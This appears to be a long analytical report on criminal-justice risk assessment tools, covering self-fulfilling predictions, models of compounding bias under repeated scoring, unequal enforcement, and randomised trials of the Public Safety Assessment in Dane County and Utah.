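Refitting can also undo a success. If the helpful programme cuts the high-risk group's rate to 30%, a refitted tool will predict 30%. If the programme accepts only people with a predicted risk above 35%, the group will lose its places and its rate will probably return to 40%. Zezulka and Genin describe a similar danger in a model of pneumonia deaths, based on a study from Pittsburgh. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who used it to decide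 whom to admit might have sent those patients home.

After a refit, the agency may never find out that the old policy was better, because it no longer applies that policy to anyone in the group. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Artificial lungs may improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital will not notice because none of them receives one. A court that detains everyone with a high score would also not notice if better support had made release safer.

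Some researchers propose that developers account for a prediction's own effect when making it. Suppose a court detains anyone with a predicted risk above 45%, and a group reoffends at a rate of 40% if released and 50% if detained. A prediction of 40% leads to release and a prediction of 50% leads to detention, so either would be perfectly calibrated. A developer who aims only for accuracy therefore has no reason to choose the prediction that leads to fewer offences. Zezulka and Genin reject this approach because a tool meant to guide decisions should do more than make its own forecasts come true.

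### Models that stay calibrated

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after people start using it, its use has left outcomes unchanged. The proof rests on a simple equation for each group:

change in outcome rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment

In the detention example, the share of high-risk people detained rises from 0 to 1 and detention adds 10 percentage points to their rate, so the group's rate rises by 10 points. A model that predicted the old rate correctly can be right about the new one only if the rate stays the same, either because the court treats the group as it did before or because the treatment does not affect the outcome.

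Such a model can still be useful to courts, although van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is not useful for making decisions. If a court uses a tool to release people it would once have detained, and they reoffend no more often than before, the tool has kept them out of prison without making the public less safe. Many supporters of risk assessment hope for this result.

The theorem shows that years of stable calibration are no evidence that a tool reduces reoffending. Stable calibration also does not prove that the tool is harmless, because the theorem assumes that nothing else changes. If detention raises a group's rate by 10 points while a fall in arrests lowers it by 10, the tool will stay calibrated and its calibration will not reveal the harm. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel out, for example if prison leads some people into gangs and gets others off drugs. The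 theorem does not apply if the agency refits the tool between the two tests, because it concerns one fixed model.

### A separate prediction for each decision

These problems arise because a tool gives one figure for a person's risk, although the risk depends on what the court does. Coston (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that most tools estimate risk under past decisions instead of under the options a judge is considering. Adjusting a tool to equalise its ordinary error rates across groups can also widen the gap between the groups' error rates when these are measured against what would have happened under a particular decision.

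Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call for "explainability-in-context", which partly means better predictions. For each person, the tool would estimate the chance of reoffending after prison and after at least one alternative, such as probation. In the detention example, the judge would see a 50% chance of reoffending after detention and a 40% chance after release. If the two figures were the same, she could be more confident that the score did not simply reflect the effect of the sentence. If the figure for prison were higher, a defence lawyer could use the difference to argue against prison.

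Separate predictions can also help people who disagree about the purpose of a policy. Zezulka and Genin discuss job training for unemployed people, which some officials want to give to those most at risk and others want to give where the money does the most good. In their earlier analysis of Swiss records, high-risk workers were less likely to get the most effective courses even though they stood to benefit the most. Both sides could therefore have supported the same policy, but they could not have seen this from a single risk score for each worker.

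Such predictions are hard to make because nobody can observe the same person after both prison and probation. A developer has to compare different people and account for why judges treated them differently. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no existing risk assessment tool that could make these predictions. They argue that developers still have a duty to try, and should be accountable for harm that results if they don't.

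One objection is that the cost could discourage companies from building tools that would do some good. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they are not calling for a ban until every tool meets the standard. A second objection is that some self-fulfilling predictions are beneficial, since a low score can keep someone out of prison and so make them less likely to reoffend. They reply that explainability-in-context is mainly a way to find out what a tool does, and does not settle which effects a court should encourage.

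Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also concede, in a 2023 draft, that a judge's own prediction can be self-fulfilling. In their example, a judge decides without any tool that a defendant is dangerous and imposes a severe sentence that leads him to reoffend. Abolishing tools would therefore not eliminate the problem. They argue that a tool's effects should be easier to trace than a judge's, which is plausible because an agency can record every score but not every private opinion. But a statewide tool can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it, whereas a judge's mistaken belief affects only her own cases.

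## How small differences grow when people are scored repeatedly

A judge's mistake can affect a person's later risk scores, because the sentence becomes part of the record used to calculate them. The effect on the next score is slight. Whether such effects add up over many assessments depends on what each new score carries over from the last.

### Daniel's second score

Suppose police arrest Daniel Price, the fictional defendant, for another nonviolent theft eight months after the first, and the earlier case ended in a misdemeanor conviction. The table compares two possible histories, using the points for new arrests that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research publishes for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In one, the judge followed the recommendation to release Daniel, and the court later fined him. In the other, the judge overrode the recommendation and jailed him for a month, and the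 court later sentenced him to time served.

| Factor | First arrest | Second arrest, after a fine | Second arrest, after a month in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearing, past two years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All other factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Score (scale 1–6) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The new conviction adds no points, because the PSA counts only whether a person has any misdemeanor conviction, and Daniel already had one. The jail sentence adds two points, which raises his score from 2 to 3. Daniel behaved the same way in both histories, and only the court's treatment of him differed. If the first theft had been a felony, both point totals would be one higher and the scores would be 3 and 4.

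The difference also lasts, because the points table sets no time limit on counting a jail sentence. If police had arrested him three months later, the missed hearing would have been more than two years old and would no longer have counted towards the new-arrest score. The totals would have been 1 and 3, but the scores would still have been 2 and 3.

However, the PSA counts only whether a person has ever received such a sentence, so a second one adds no points.

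In its scoring manual, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research asks staff to tell the judge when a score has changed solely because of a new warrant for a missed hearing. A court could ask for a similar note when a jail sentence accounts for the change.

### A model of repeated scoring

Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, built a mathematical model of what could happen over many assessments. In his example, a parole officer scores someone at every meeting. A high score leads to a curfew, which makes it harder to find work and so makes a violation more likely before the next meeting.

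In the model, each assessment labels a person either high risk (*X* = 1) or low risk (*X* = 0). The label is partly a matter of chance, because a judge or officer makes the final decision. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability that assessment number *i* produces a high-risk label. Everyone starts at 50%, and from the second assessment onwards the probability follows this rule:

*p*(*i*) = *p*(*i* − 1) × *i*/(*i* + 1) + *X*(*i* − 1) × 1/(*i* + 1)

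The new probability of a high-risk label is a weighted average of the old probability and the latest label. After one high-risk label, the probability of another is 0.5 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3, or 67%. After two in a row, it is 75%. Later labels matter less, and by the hundredth assessment a single label moves the probability by less than one percentage point. Laufer reasons that one more assessment should change little for someone with a long history.

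The same rule describes a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one blue ball, for high risk, and one red ball, for low risk. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with *k* more of the same colour, and repeats. If *k* is 1 and the first ball is blue, the urn now holds two blue balls and one red, so the probability of drawing blue again is 67%.

To see why the two are equivalent, let *n* be the number of balls before a draw and *p* the share that are blue. The urn then holds *pn* blue balls. After the draw it holds *pn* + *kX* blue balls out of *n* + *k*, so the new share is:

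*p* × *n*/(*n* + *k*) + *X* × *k*/(*n* + *k*)

This is Laufer's rule when *k* = 1 and there are two balls at the start. *k* controls how strongly each decision affects the next, and it does not have to be a whole number.

### How far identical people drift apart

In a Pólya urn, the share of blue balls eventually settles near a fixed value that differs from urn to urn. If each urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains *k* balls of the drawn colour after each draw, the final values follow a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/*k*. Their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the average, is √(*k*/(4(*k* + 2))). It cannot exceed 0.5, the value it would have if half the urns, each representing a person, ended at 0% blue and the other half at 100%.

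| *k* | Chance of a high-risk label after one high-risk label | Long-run standard deviation | People who end below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.11 | Almost none |
| 1 | 67% | 0.29 | 20% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.46 | 81% |

When decisions have little effect on later scores (*k* = 0.1), about 93% of people end with a risk between 30% and 70%. When the effect is large (*k* = 10), most people end near either extreme. Everyone started with the same risk, so the whole difference comes from chance in the early labels.

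An agency could not confirm this process by finding the same spread in its own records. When *k* is 1, the chance of two high-risk labels in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Now suppose labels have no effect, and each person has a fixed chance of a high-risk label, with these chances spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the population. The chance that a randomly chosen person gets two in a row is again 1/3. A population with fixed chances can match the process in this way for every sequence of labels and every value of *k*, which is a known property of Pólya's urn.

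People with many high scores may have been high risk from the start, or their early scores may have led to the later ones. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs decisions that differed for reasons unrelated to the person, such as random assignment to a strict or lenient judge.

### When a gap between groups widens

The drift between individuals does not by itself widen a gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 people start at 50% and *k* is 1. After one assessment, about 500 of them are at 67% and 500 are at 33%, so the average is still 50%. This holds at every step, because the expected value of the label *X* is *p*:

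expected new *p* = *p* × *n*/(*n* + *k*) + *p* × *k*/(*n* + *k*) = *p*

Laufer concludes in his undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*, that repeated scoring in his model preserves an unequal start but does not make it worse on average. If one group starts at an average of 60% and another at 40%, the expected gap is still 20 percentage points after a hundred assessments.

A bias that enters at every assessment has a different effect. Laufer writes in the abstract of his 2020 paper that even an undetectable bias can amplify over a series of decisions, but the paper contains no simulation of a biased tool. The thesis does. Its biased version gives a small constant weight, ρ, to a person's race:

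*p*(*i*) = γ × *p*(*i* − 1) + ρ × *R* + (1 − γ − ρ) × *X*(*i* − 1)

Here γ is *i*/(*i* + 1), as before, and *R* is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person. Tools do not use race as an input, so ρ represents the effect of inputs correlated with race. Laufer's examples include education, age at first arrest and the criminal history of relatives.

Laufer sets ρ at 0.01, so each update moves the expected probability 1% of the way towards 100% for Black people and 1% of the way towards zero for white people. If both groups start at 50%, the expected gap after *n* updates is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

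| Updates | Black people, expected probability | White people, expected probability | Gap | People needed per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point | About 39,000 |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | About 430 |
| 20 | 59% | 41% | 18 points | About 120 |
| 100 | 82% | 18% | 63 points | Under 20 |

The gap grows more slowly over time. The first update adds a full point, while the hundredth adds only about 0.4 points. These additions accumulate because each new probability builds on the last. If every score started afresh from 50%, the same bias would produce a one-point gap each time.

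The expected gap between groups also does not depend on *k*. Strong decisions push individuals further apart without making groups diverge faster. An agency worried about group disparities should therefore look for errors that recur at each assessment and stay on the record.

The number of updates also matters. A prisoner in Catalonia assessed every six months would reach ten updates in five years and a hundred in fifty. The 63-point figure is the equation's long-run result, and few people will ever have that many assessments.

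### Why a single validation would miss it

Laufer's thesis asserts that a weight of 0.01 could escape a validation study, but gives no calculation. A standard one supports him. If a validator compares the share of people labelled high risk in two groups of 1,000, and both shares are near 50%, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044

A one-point gap is well within this margin of about four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the validator would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5/0.01², or about 39,000, people in each group. The PATTERN study had 40,293 people in total, too few for two groups of that size. The Kentucky study of the PSA had over 168,000 cases, which could have been enough if each group had at least 39,000.

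The task is harder in practice because real groups differ in their criminal records. A validator who found a one-point gap in high-risk labels would still have to show that the difference in records did not explain it.

After ten updates, the expected gap would be large enough to detect with about 430 people per group. Following groups of that size through ten assessments could therefore reveal an accumulated bias that a much larger study of first scores would miss.

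PATTERN's overestimate of Black men's risk was large enough to find in a single study, but that study did not measure whether the bias accumulates from one score to the next.

### What the model leaves out

Laufer assumes the size of the effects. He calls the results "purely theoretical" and chose *k* and ρ to illustrate them. He also analysed sentencing records from Philadelphia, but did not use them to set either value. With *k* = 10, a single high-risk label raises the probability of another from 50% to 92%, and he offers no evidence that any real decision has so strong an effect.

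The model also uses *p* for both a person's chance of getting a high-risk label and their actual chance of offending, which can differ. Daniel's month in jail raises his next score whether or not it makes him more likely to offend. If it doesn't, the higher score overstates his risk relative to the Daniel who paid a fine, and the remedy is to change how the tool counts jail sentences. If it does, the higher score may be accurate, and the remedy is to change the decision to jail him.

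Laufer writes that his simulations show how a tool can pass validity tests and still treat groups unequally. But the model has no separate record of who reoffends, so nobody could run a validation study on it. His argument that one-time tests miss accumulated effects is sound in principle, but his simulations do not include such a test.

In the biased version, the three weights must add up to 1 and none may be negative, so ρ cannot exceed 1/(*i* + 1). With ρ = 0.01, the weight on the latest label would fall below zero after the 99th assessment. Laufer's claim that Black people's probability eventually converges to 100% and white people's to zero therefore depends on assessments that his own conditions rule out. This limit barely affects the table, since the expected gap at the 99th assessment is also about 63 points.

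A more important assumption is that the bias lowers white people's scores as much as it raises Black people's. If it raised Black people's scores and left white people's at 50%, the gap would be half as large.

The urn also keeps every ball, so old events count as much as recent ones. Laufer acknowledges in a footnote that real tools may treat the two differently, citing the PSA's two-year limit on missed hearings. He argues that tools mostly count the total number of past events, but this describes the PSA poorly. Several of its factors depend only on whether something has ever happened, so repeated events stop adding points, as Daniel's second score shows.

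To show how much forgetting matters, the table compares the other assumptions with one in which both groups' probabilities move a tenth of the way back to 50% after each update.

| Expected gap, in points | 10 updates | 20 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer's biased version | 10 | 18 | 63 |
| Bias raises one group's scores only | 5 | 9 | 32 |
| Laufer's version with a tenth forgotten each time | 6 | 7 | 8 |

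With forgetting, the gap levels off at about eight points. That is eight times the bias in a single assessment, but much smaller than the near-total separation in Laufer's simulation. The figure of one tenth is as arbitrary as Laufer's 0.01, and the right value would differ between tools.

Several inputs lower PATTERN scores. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, published by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), shows that a woman under 26 gets 30 points for her age on the scale for general reoffending. This falls by six points with each higher age band and reaches zero after 60. On the same scale, a man loses three points for completing one programme and nine for completing four. A man with 44 points who completed four programmes would drop to 35 and move from medium to low risk, unless his score for violent reoffending kept him in the higher category.

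Dynamic inputs can also push scores up. Laufer's thesis lists common inputs, including work, housing, family and drug use, and argues that months of detention affect nearly all of them. A man who loses his job while in jail may score higher on a tool such as the LSI-R at his next assessment, even if he has committed no new offence.

Points from an old conviction can remain after the law changes. Under the PSA manual, staff still count a conviction as a felony if the state has since reduced the offence to a misdemeanor. A court can remove the points by expunging the conviction, because staff do not count expunged cases.

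### Unequal enforcement as a repeated bias

Laufer does not identify a source for his constant bias, but unequal policing is a plausible one. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same offence, that disparity can affect their records again with each new offence.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this affects risk scores. They took a random sample of 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They calculated four scores for each person: the PSA's scores for new arrests and new violent arrests, the score from Virginia's pretrial tool, and the score from a reconviction scale used in England and Wales. They found only small differences in scores between Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records.

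The researchers repeated the comparison with estimated offences in place of arrests. In national surveys, people report their own drug use and drink-driving, and victims report other crimes. The researchers used these surveys to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest in each group. Dividing arrests by that rate gives an estimate of total offences. For example, if police make an arrest for 5% of offences in one group and 10% in another, ten arrests imply 200 offences in the first group and 100 in the second. The researchers distributed the offences that did not lead to an arrest at random among people in the sample, giving more to those with more arrests for the same type of crime.

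| Black people's scores above white people's, as a share of the score's range | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| English and Welsh reconviction scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8% | 10.7% |

A gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point on the PSA's scale of 1 to 6. That is small for any one person, but more than six times the gap found in a comparison based on arrests. An evaluator who treats arrests as a full record of offending will miss most of the gap.

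The estimates are uncertain because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one county and had no data on how unobserved offences are distributed among individuals. The gap between Black and white people remained when they varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people changed a good deal, partly because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate arrest rates for that group.

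Zilka and colleagues scored each person once and did not simulate the decisions that followed. The gap they measured reflects everything in a person's record up to that point, so it cannot be used as a value for Laufer's ρ, which is a bias per assessment. The results by age only partly fit the idea that differences accumulate. For the Virginia tool, matching on estimated offences added 9.1 percentage points to the gap among men aged 30 and over, compared with 5.0 among younger men. The PSA's scores showed no clear difference by age. The method may also contribute to the larger increase among older men, because it assigns more unobserved offences to people with more arrests, and older people have had more time to be arrested.

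The researchers recommend that developers consider giving less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where enforcement differs most between groups. This would reduce the bias before it could affect a later score.

Unequal enforcement also complicates the common defence that differences in risk scores reflect criminal history rather than bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a federal probation tool that gives Black people higher scores on average. An earlier study attributed 66% of the difference to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely, arguing that criminal history is not a proxy for race. But if unequal enforcement helped to produce those histories, some of that 66% could reflect bias.

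A score can also lead directly to an arrest. The same article describes the Strategic Subject List, on which Chicago police ranked people by their chance of being a victim or perpetrator of gun violence. Officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects. The scores predicted arrests rather than involvement in gun violence.

### Simulations of policing

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback more fully in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime from past records to direct patrols. Officers then record more crime in the places they patrol, and the new records influence the next forecast.

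*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three predictive policing systems in Baltimore. Racial bias grew over time in most scenarios. In those where it shrank, police had focused most on one group at the start and were shifting their attention towards another. If the simulation had run for longer, the gap might have closed and then reopened in the other direction. An agency that sees a disparity shrink over two or three years cannot assume that it will stay small.

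Enforcing a fairness rule at every step does not guarantee that a disadvantaged group will benefit over time. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an analysis of two common rules, demographic parity and equal opportunity, in which either rule could leave such a group better off, unchanged or worse off, depending on the conditions. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions in each group, while equal opportunity requires equal rates among the people in each group who would succeed.

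Better data collection may help more. *FairSense* (2025) presents software for simulating long-term fairness and applies it to predictive policing. The results suggest that discovering more of the crime outside heavily patrolled areas is important, which agrees with an earlier mathematical analysis. The developers did not check their simulation against real events, so this agreement shows only that two models with related assumptions reach a similar answer.

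### A simulation based on probation records

In *The Dynamic and Endogenous Behavior of Re-Offense Risk*, Zhang, Shi and Ward (2026) estimated some of the effects that Laufer assumed, using records of 9,374 felony cases from across the United States in which probation began between 1986 and 1989. They simulated people on probation in Baltimore, where a treatment programme, such as drug counselling or help with finding work, has too few places for everyone.

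In their model, each additional arrest raises a person's rate of reoffending by about 21%. The rate is about 24% lower for someone in their thirties than for an otherwise similar person in their early twenties, so ageing by a decade offsets one additional arrest but not two. Laufer's urn model does not include ageing, so it overstates how strongly an early label determines a person's later risk.

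The 21% is an association, and some of it may exist because people with many arrests were already at higher risk. The simulation assumes the arrest causes all of it. It also assumes that more offending in a community raises everyone's risk, so treating one person can help others.

The researchers compared three ways of filling the places: highest risk first, lowest risk first, and youngest first, with ties in age going to the lower-risk person. In their main scenarios, treatment reduces a typical person's chance of offending within two years by about a quarter. The table shows the long-run results under two assumptions about how often an offence leads to prison.

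| Offences prevented per 100 people in each 100-day period | 2.4% of offences lead to prison | 8.4% of offences lead to prison |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Lowest risk first | 2.0 | No clear effect |
| Youngest first | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Over the first 3,000 days (about eight years), treating the highest-risk people first prevented the most offences under every combination of prison rate and follow-up length the researchers tested. In the long run, no policy was always best. When few offences led to prison, people stayed in the community and could be arrested many times, so there was more benefit in treating them before their risk had risen. When prison was more likely, fewer people stayed in the community long enough for early treatment to matter.

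The best policy also depended on how long the simulation followed people after probation. When the follow-up averaged one year, treating the highest-risk people first became the better choice once about 1% of offences led to prison, but this threshold rose to about 6% when the follow-up averaged about five and a half years. An agency that judged its programme by short-term results could therefore choose a policy that leads to more offences later.

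An average can also hide a policy's effects on different groups. In one test, Zhang and colleagues assumed that treatment worked much better for low-risk people. Treating them first helped more of them finish probation and leave the system, and fewer became high risk. But offences per person fell no further than under the policy of treating high-risk people first, and sometimes fell less. Those who remained high risk, most of them untreated, offended more often and accounted for most of the offences.

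The simulation does not compare racial groups, which the researchers leave to future work. It also removes people permanently once they go to prison, so while it can show how arrests accumulate among people in the community, it cannot show whether a prison sentence makes someone more likely to offend after release.

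## What is known about how scores change decisions and decisions change reoffending

A simulation requires assumptions about how strongly a score affects a decision and how strongly that decision affects later offending. Researchers have measured both effects on real defendants, mostly in separate studies. Two American trials tested whether judges decide differently when they see a score. Other studies compare people judges detained or imprisoned with similar people they released.

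A tool can have a compounding effect only if its scores change decisions and those decisions change reoffending, although a decision can also raise a person's next score through their record or circumstances.

### The trial in Dane County

When researchers compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, they can mistake the effect of another reform for that of the tool. Some, including Albright (2019) and Stevenson and Doleac (2022), have reduced this problem by comparing cases on either side of a tool's threshold, or places that adopted a tool at different times. Random assignment addresses the problem more directly.

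Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and, in even-numbered cases, gave the court a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The court got no printout in odd-numbered cases. In all cases it had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job and family ties.

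A judicial officer called a commissioner then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person leave jail without depositing money. This choice did not fully determine who went home, because some people paid their bail and the jail held some people with signature bonds at the request of another authority, such as immigration.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The commissioner's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. The table shows what this meant for defendants.

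| Dane County defendants given cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All defendants | 25% | 26% |

The score changed which people got cash bail, with little change in the total number. Commissioners who saw the printout still gave a signature bond to almost half the people for whom the tool recommended bail.

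The final results show the same pattern. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of that gap, since 30% got it with the score and 19% without. But the trial found no significant change in new arrests, new violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the case closed or measures of racial fairness. Police rearrested 28% of people in the group with scores and 27% in the group without.

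Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is stronger than the figures support. In a sample as small as the interim one, the margin of error for the difference in new arrests would be about plus or minus four percentage points. The final sample should give a smaller margin, but the score changed so few decisions that a harmful effect could still be too small to detect.

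For example, suppose cash bail raised a person's chance of a new arrest by 20 percentage points. In the interim data, the score led to bail for about 8 more of every 100 people for whom the tool recommended it. The new-arrest rate in that group would rise by only 1.6 points (0.08 × 20). A trial would need about 12,000 people from that group with scores and 12,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

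### Whether the score made decisions more accurate

A trial can measure whether a score improves decisions even though nobody knows what the detained people would have done. Suppose commissioners who do not see the score release 700 of 1,000 people, and 140 of those released miss court. Commissioners who see the score also release 700 of another 1,000 people, and 120 of those miss court. Showing commissioners the score has therefore prevented 20 mistaken releases.

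Because of random assignment, about the same number of people in each group would come to court if released. Commissioners who saw the score released 580 of these people and the others released 560, so showing the score also prevented 20 mistaken detentions.

Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions in Dane County. They also estimated that if the commissioner had followed every recommendation, the decisions would have been significantly less accurate for missed hearings and new violent arrests, partly because the tool tended to recommend bail for people who did not need it. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model also made the decisions worse.

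A county therefore should not assume that a high override rate is a problem. In Dane County, some overrides corrected the tool's mistakes, and following the tool more often would have led to more unnecessary bail.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lack of improvement, one of which is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. The rate of missed hearings there rose only modestly with the score. But that evidence covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases closed, so selective labels could make the score look weaker than it was.

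The other explanation is that bail seldom changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that about 5% of arrested people would miss court or offend if released on a signature bond but not if given bail, and that the decision makes no difference to whether the rest do so.

The size of the effect on decisions also depends on the judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to recommendations to different degrees and tests how the estimated effect changes when different judges hear the cases. A county whose judges almost always follow recommendations could see a much larger effect than Dane County did.

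The county did not wait for the results before ending randomization. In December 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final report came out four years later.

### Utah's judges and the PSA

In a randomised trial in four Utah counties, showing judges the PSA made them more lenient (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The judges made the first bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could argue about the score. The analysis covers 9,855 cases and includes only each person's first arrest during the study.

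The PSA recommended release without bail for about two-thirds of these people. The published figures imply the following rates.

| Utah defendants given cash bail | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without bail | 80% | 72% |
| Tool recommended against it | 85% | 84% |
| All defendants | 82% | 76% |

Judges who saw the score still rejected most of its recommendations to release, as judges in Santa Cruz County did. But those recommendations made some judges more likely to release, while recommendations against release had almost no effect.

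The figures also imply that, within two years, police rearrested about 17.1% of the group with scores and 16.2% of the other group. The difference is within the margin of error of about 1.5 points. Utah's judges therefore required bail from fewer people without a detectable rise in rearrests.

The two trials suggest that a tool's effect depends on how its recommendations compare with what judges already do. Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations, so seeing them led to less bail. In Dane County the recommendations were usually harsher than the judges, but they moved decisions in both directions and the changes roughly cancelled out. If bail does harm people's later records, the PSA could have reduced that harm in Utah while shifting it from some defendants to others in Dane County.

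Neither result shows that judges follow scores equally for Black and white defendants. The Dane County trial compared hearings with and without the score and found no difference in its measures of racial fairness. Commissioners could still have treated the two groups differently in both kinds of hearing.

Arnold and colleagues (2018) found significant racial bias in bail decisions by judges in Miami and Philadelphia. They studied defendants whom judges had narrowly decided to release. Black and white defendants in this group would offend at similar rates if judges applied the same standard to everyone. A risk assessment tool does not remove such bias if judges make exceptions to its recommendations more readily for one group, so there is some reason to check whether they do.

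### Prosecutors and open prison in Catalonia

Other officials can weaken the link between a score and a decision. Catalan prison staff use RisCanvi's risk levels when they consider whether a prisoner should move to a less strict regime. The least strict is the "third grade", or open prison.

Albert González-Jiménez, a criminal justice researcher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, concludes that prosecutors distrust the prison system and obstruct access to open prison, taking a defensive approach towards people they consider dangerous. El Món reported on his study in *Aquests són els motius del bloqueig sistemàtic de la fiscalia* (2026).

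This matters for tools with dynamic inputs, which are supposed to reward progress. A prisoner might complete treatment and receive a lower RisCanvi score, but stay in the same regime because a prosecutor opposes the move. Rising scores could then lead to stricter conditions more reliably than falling scores lead to better ones. An agency would miss this if it checked only whether its own staff follow the tool.

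### What pretrial detention does to a person's record

Judges usually detain people who already seem more likely to offend, so simply comparing detained and released defendants is a poor way to measure the effect of detention. Researchers can solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges randomly.

Suppose strict judges detain 60 of every 100 defendants and lenient judges detain 40. If 54 of the strict judges' defendants are later convicted, compared with 50 of the lenient judges', the 20 extra detentions lead to four extra convictions. Detention therefore raises the chance of conviction by 20 percentage points (4/20) for defendants whom strict judges would detain and lenient judges would release. The method assumes that strict judges affect convictions only by detaining more people. If they also impose tougher conditions on the people they release, those conditions may explain some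 of the difference.

Dobbie and colleagues used chance differences between court decisions in Philadelphia to study the effects of pretrial detention. Laufer (2021), in *Beyond Validity*, summarises their finding that people detained before trial were more likely to accept a plea deal and be found guilty, because detention weakened their bargaining position. Someone who can go home by pleading guilty has a strong reason to do so, even if the case against them is weak.

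A guilty plea can raise a person's next score without any change in behaviour. Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old for theft, and she has no criminal record. If she goes home and the prosecutor drops the case, the arrest adds nothing to her PSA score for new arrests the next time she is assessed. If she spends three weeks in jail and pleads guilty to a misdemeanor in return for a sentence of time served, she gets one point for the conviction and two for the jail sentence. This gives her a score of 3 on the scale of 1 to 6.

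The Dane County trial could not have detected this effect, because its outcomes did not include guilty pleas or sentences. In the trial, the PSA did not change the number of days people spent in jail, which suggests that any effect on pleas was small on average. The effect could differ in places where people cannot pay even low bail. In Philadelphia, over half of the people in pretrial detention could have left for a deposit of $1,000 or less, according to Laufer.

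Evidence from Harris County, which includes Houston, also suggests that less detention leads to fewer convictions. The county stopped requiring cash bail for most misdemeanors. Duke University's Wilson Center reports in *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* that the share of people arrested for misdemeanors who stayed in jail until their cases ended fell from over 60% in 2015 to about 10%. Convictions fell, while acquittals and dismissals rose. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than a comparison between judges, because prosecutors or police may also have changed their practices.

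Detention may also affect behaviour. Laufer cites a study by Gupta and colleagues that found more reoffending among people detained in Philadelphia, and another with similar results in Texas. A higher reoffending rate can reflect both a change in behaviour and harsher treatment by police and prosecutors, who may respond more severely to the same conduct when a person has a new conviction.

Detention can also change circumstances that some tools measure. Dobbie and colleagues found that it reduced people's later income, which matters for tools that include employment, such as the LSI-R.

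### Whether prison makes people more likely to reoffend

The evidence on prison is more mixed. Harding and colleagues used the chance assignment of judges to study people convicted of felonies in Michigan and found that a prison sentence made later imprisonment more likely. Laufer gives the increase as 18–19%, which could mean percent or percentage points. If 30% of people would have been imprisoned later without the prison sentence, an increase in percent would raise that figure to about 36%, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to about 49%.

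Later imprisonment does not always mean a new crime, because a person on parole can go back to prison for missing an appointment or failing a drug test, neither of which would be an offence for anyone else. Bhati and Piquero found that imprisonment did little to increase offending, and that most later time in custody came from violations of the terms of release.

Such violations can still raise a person's score on tools that count them, such as California's static risk tool.

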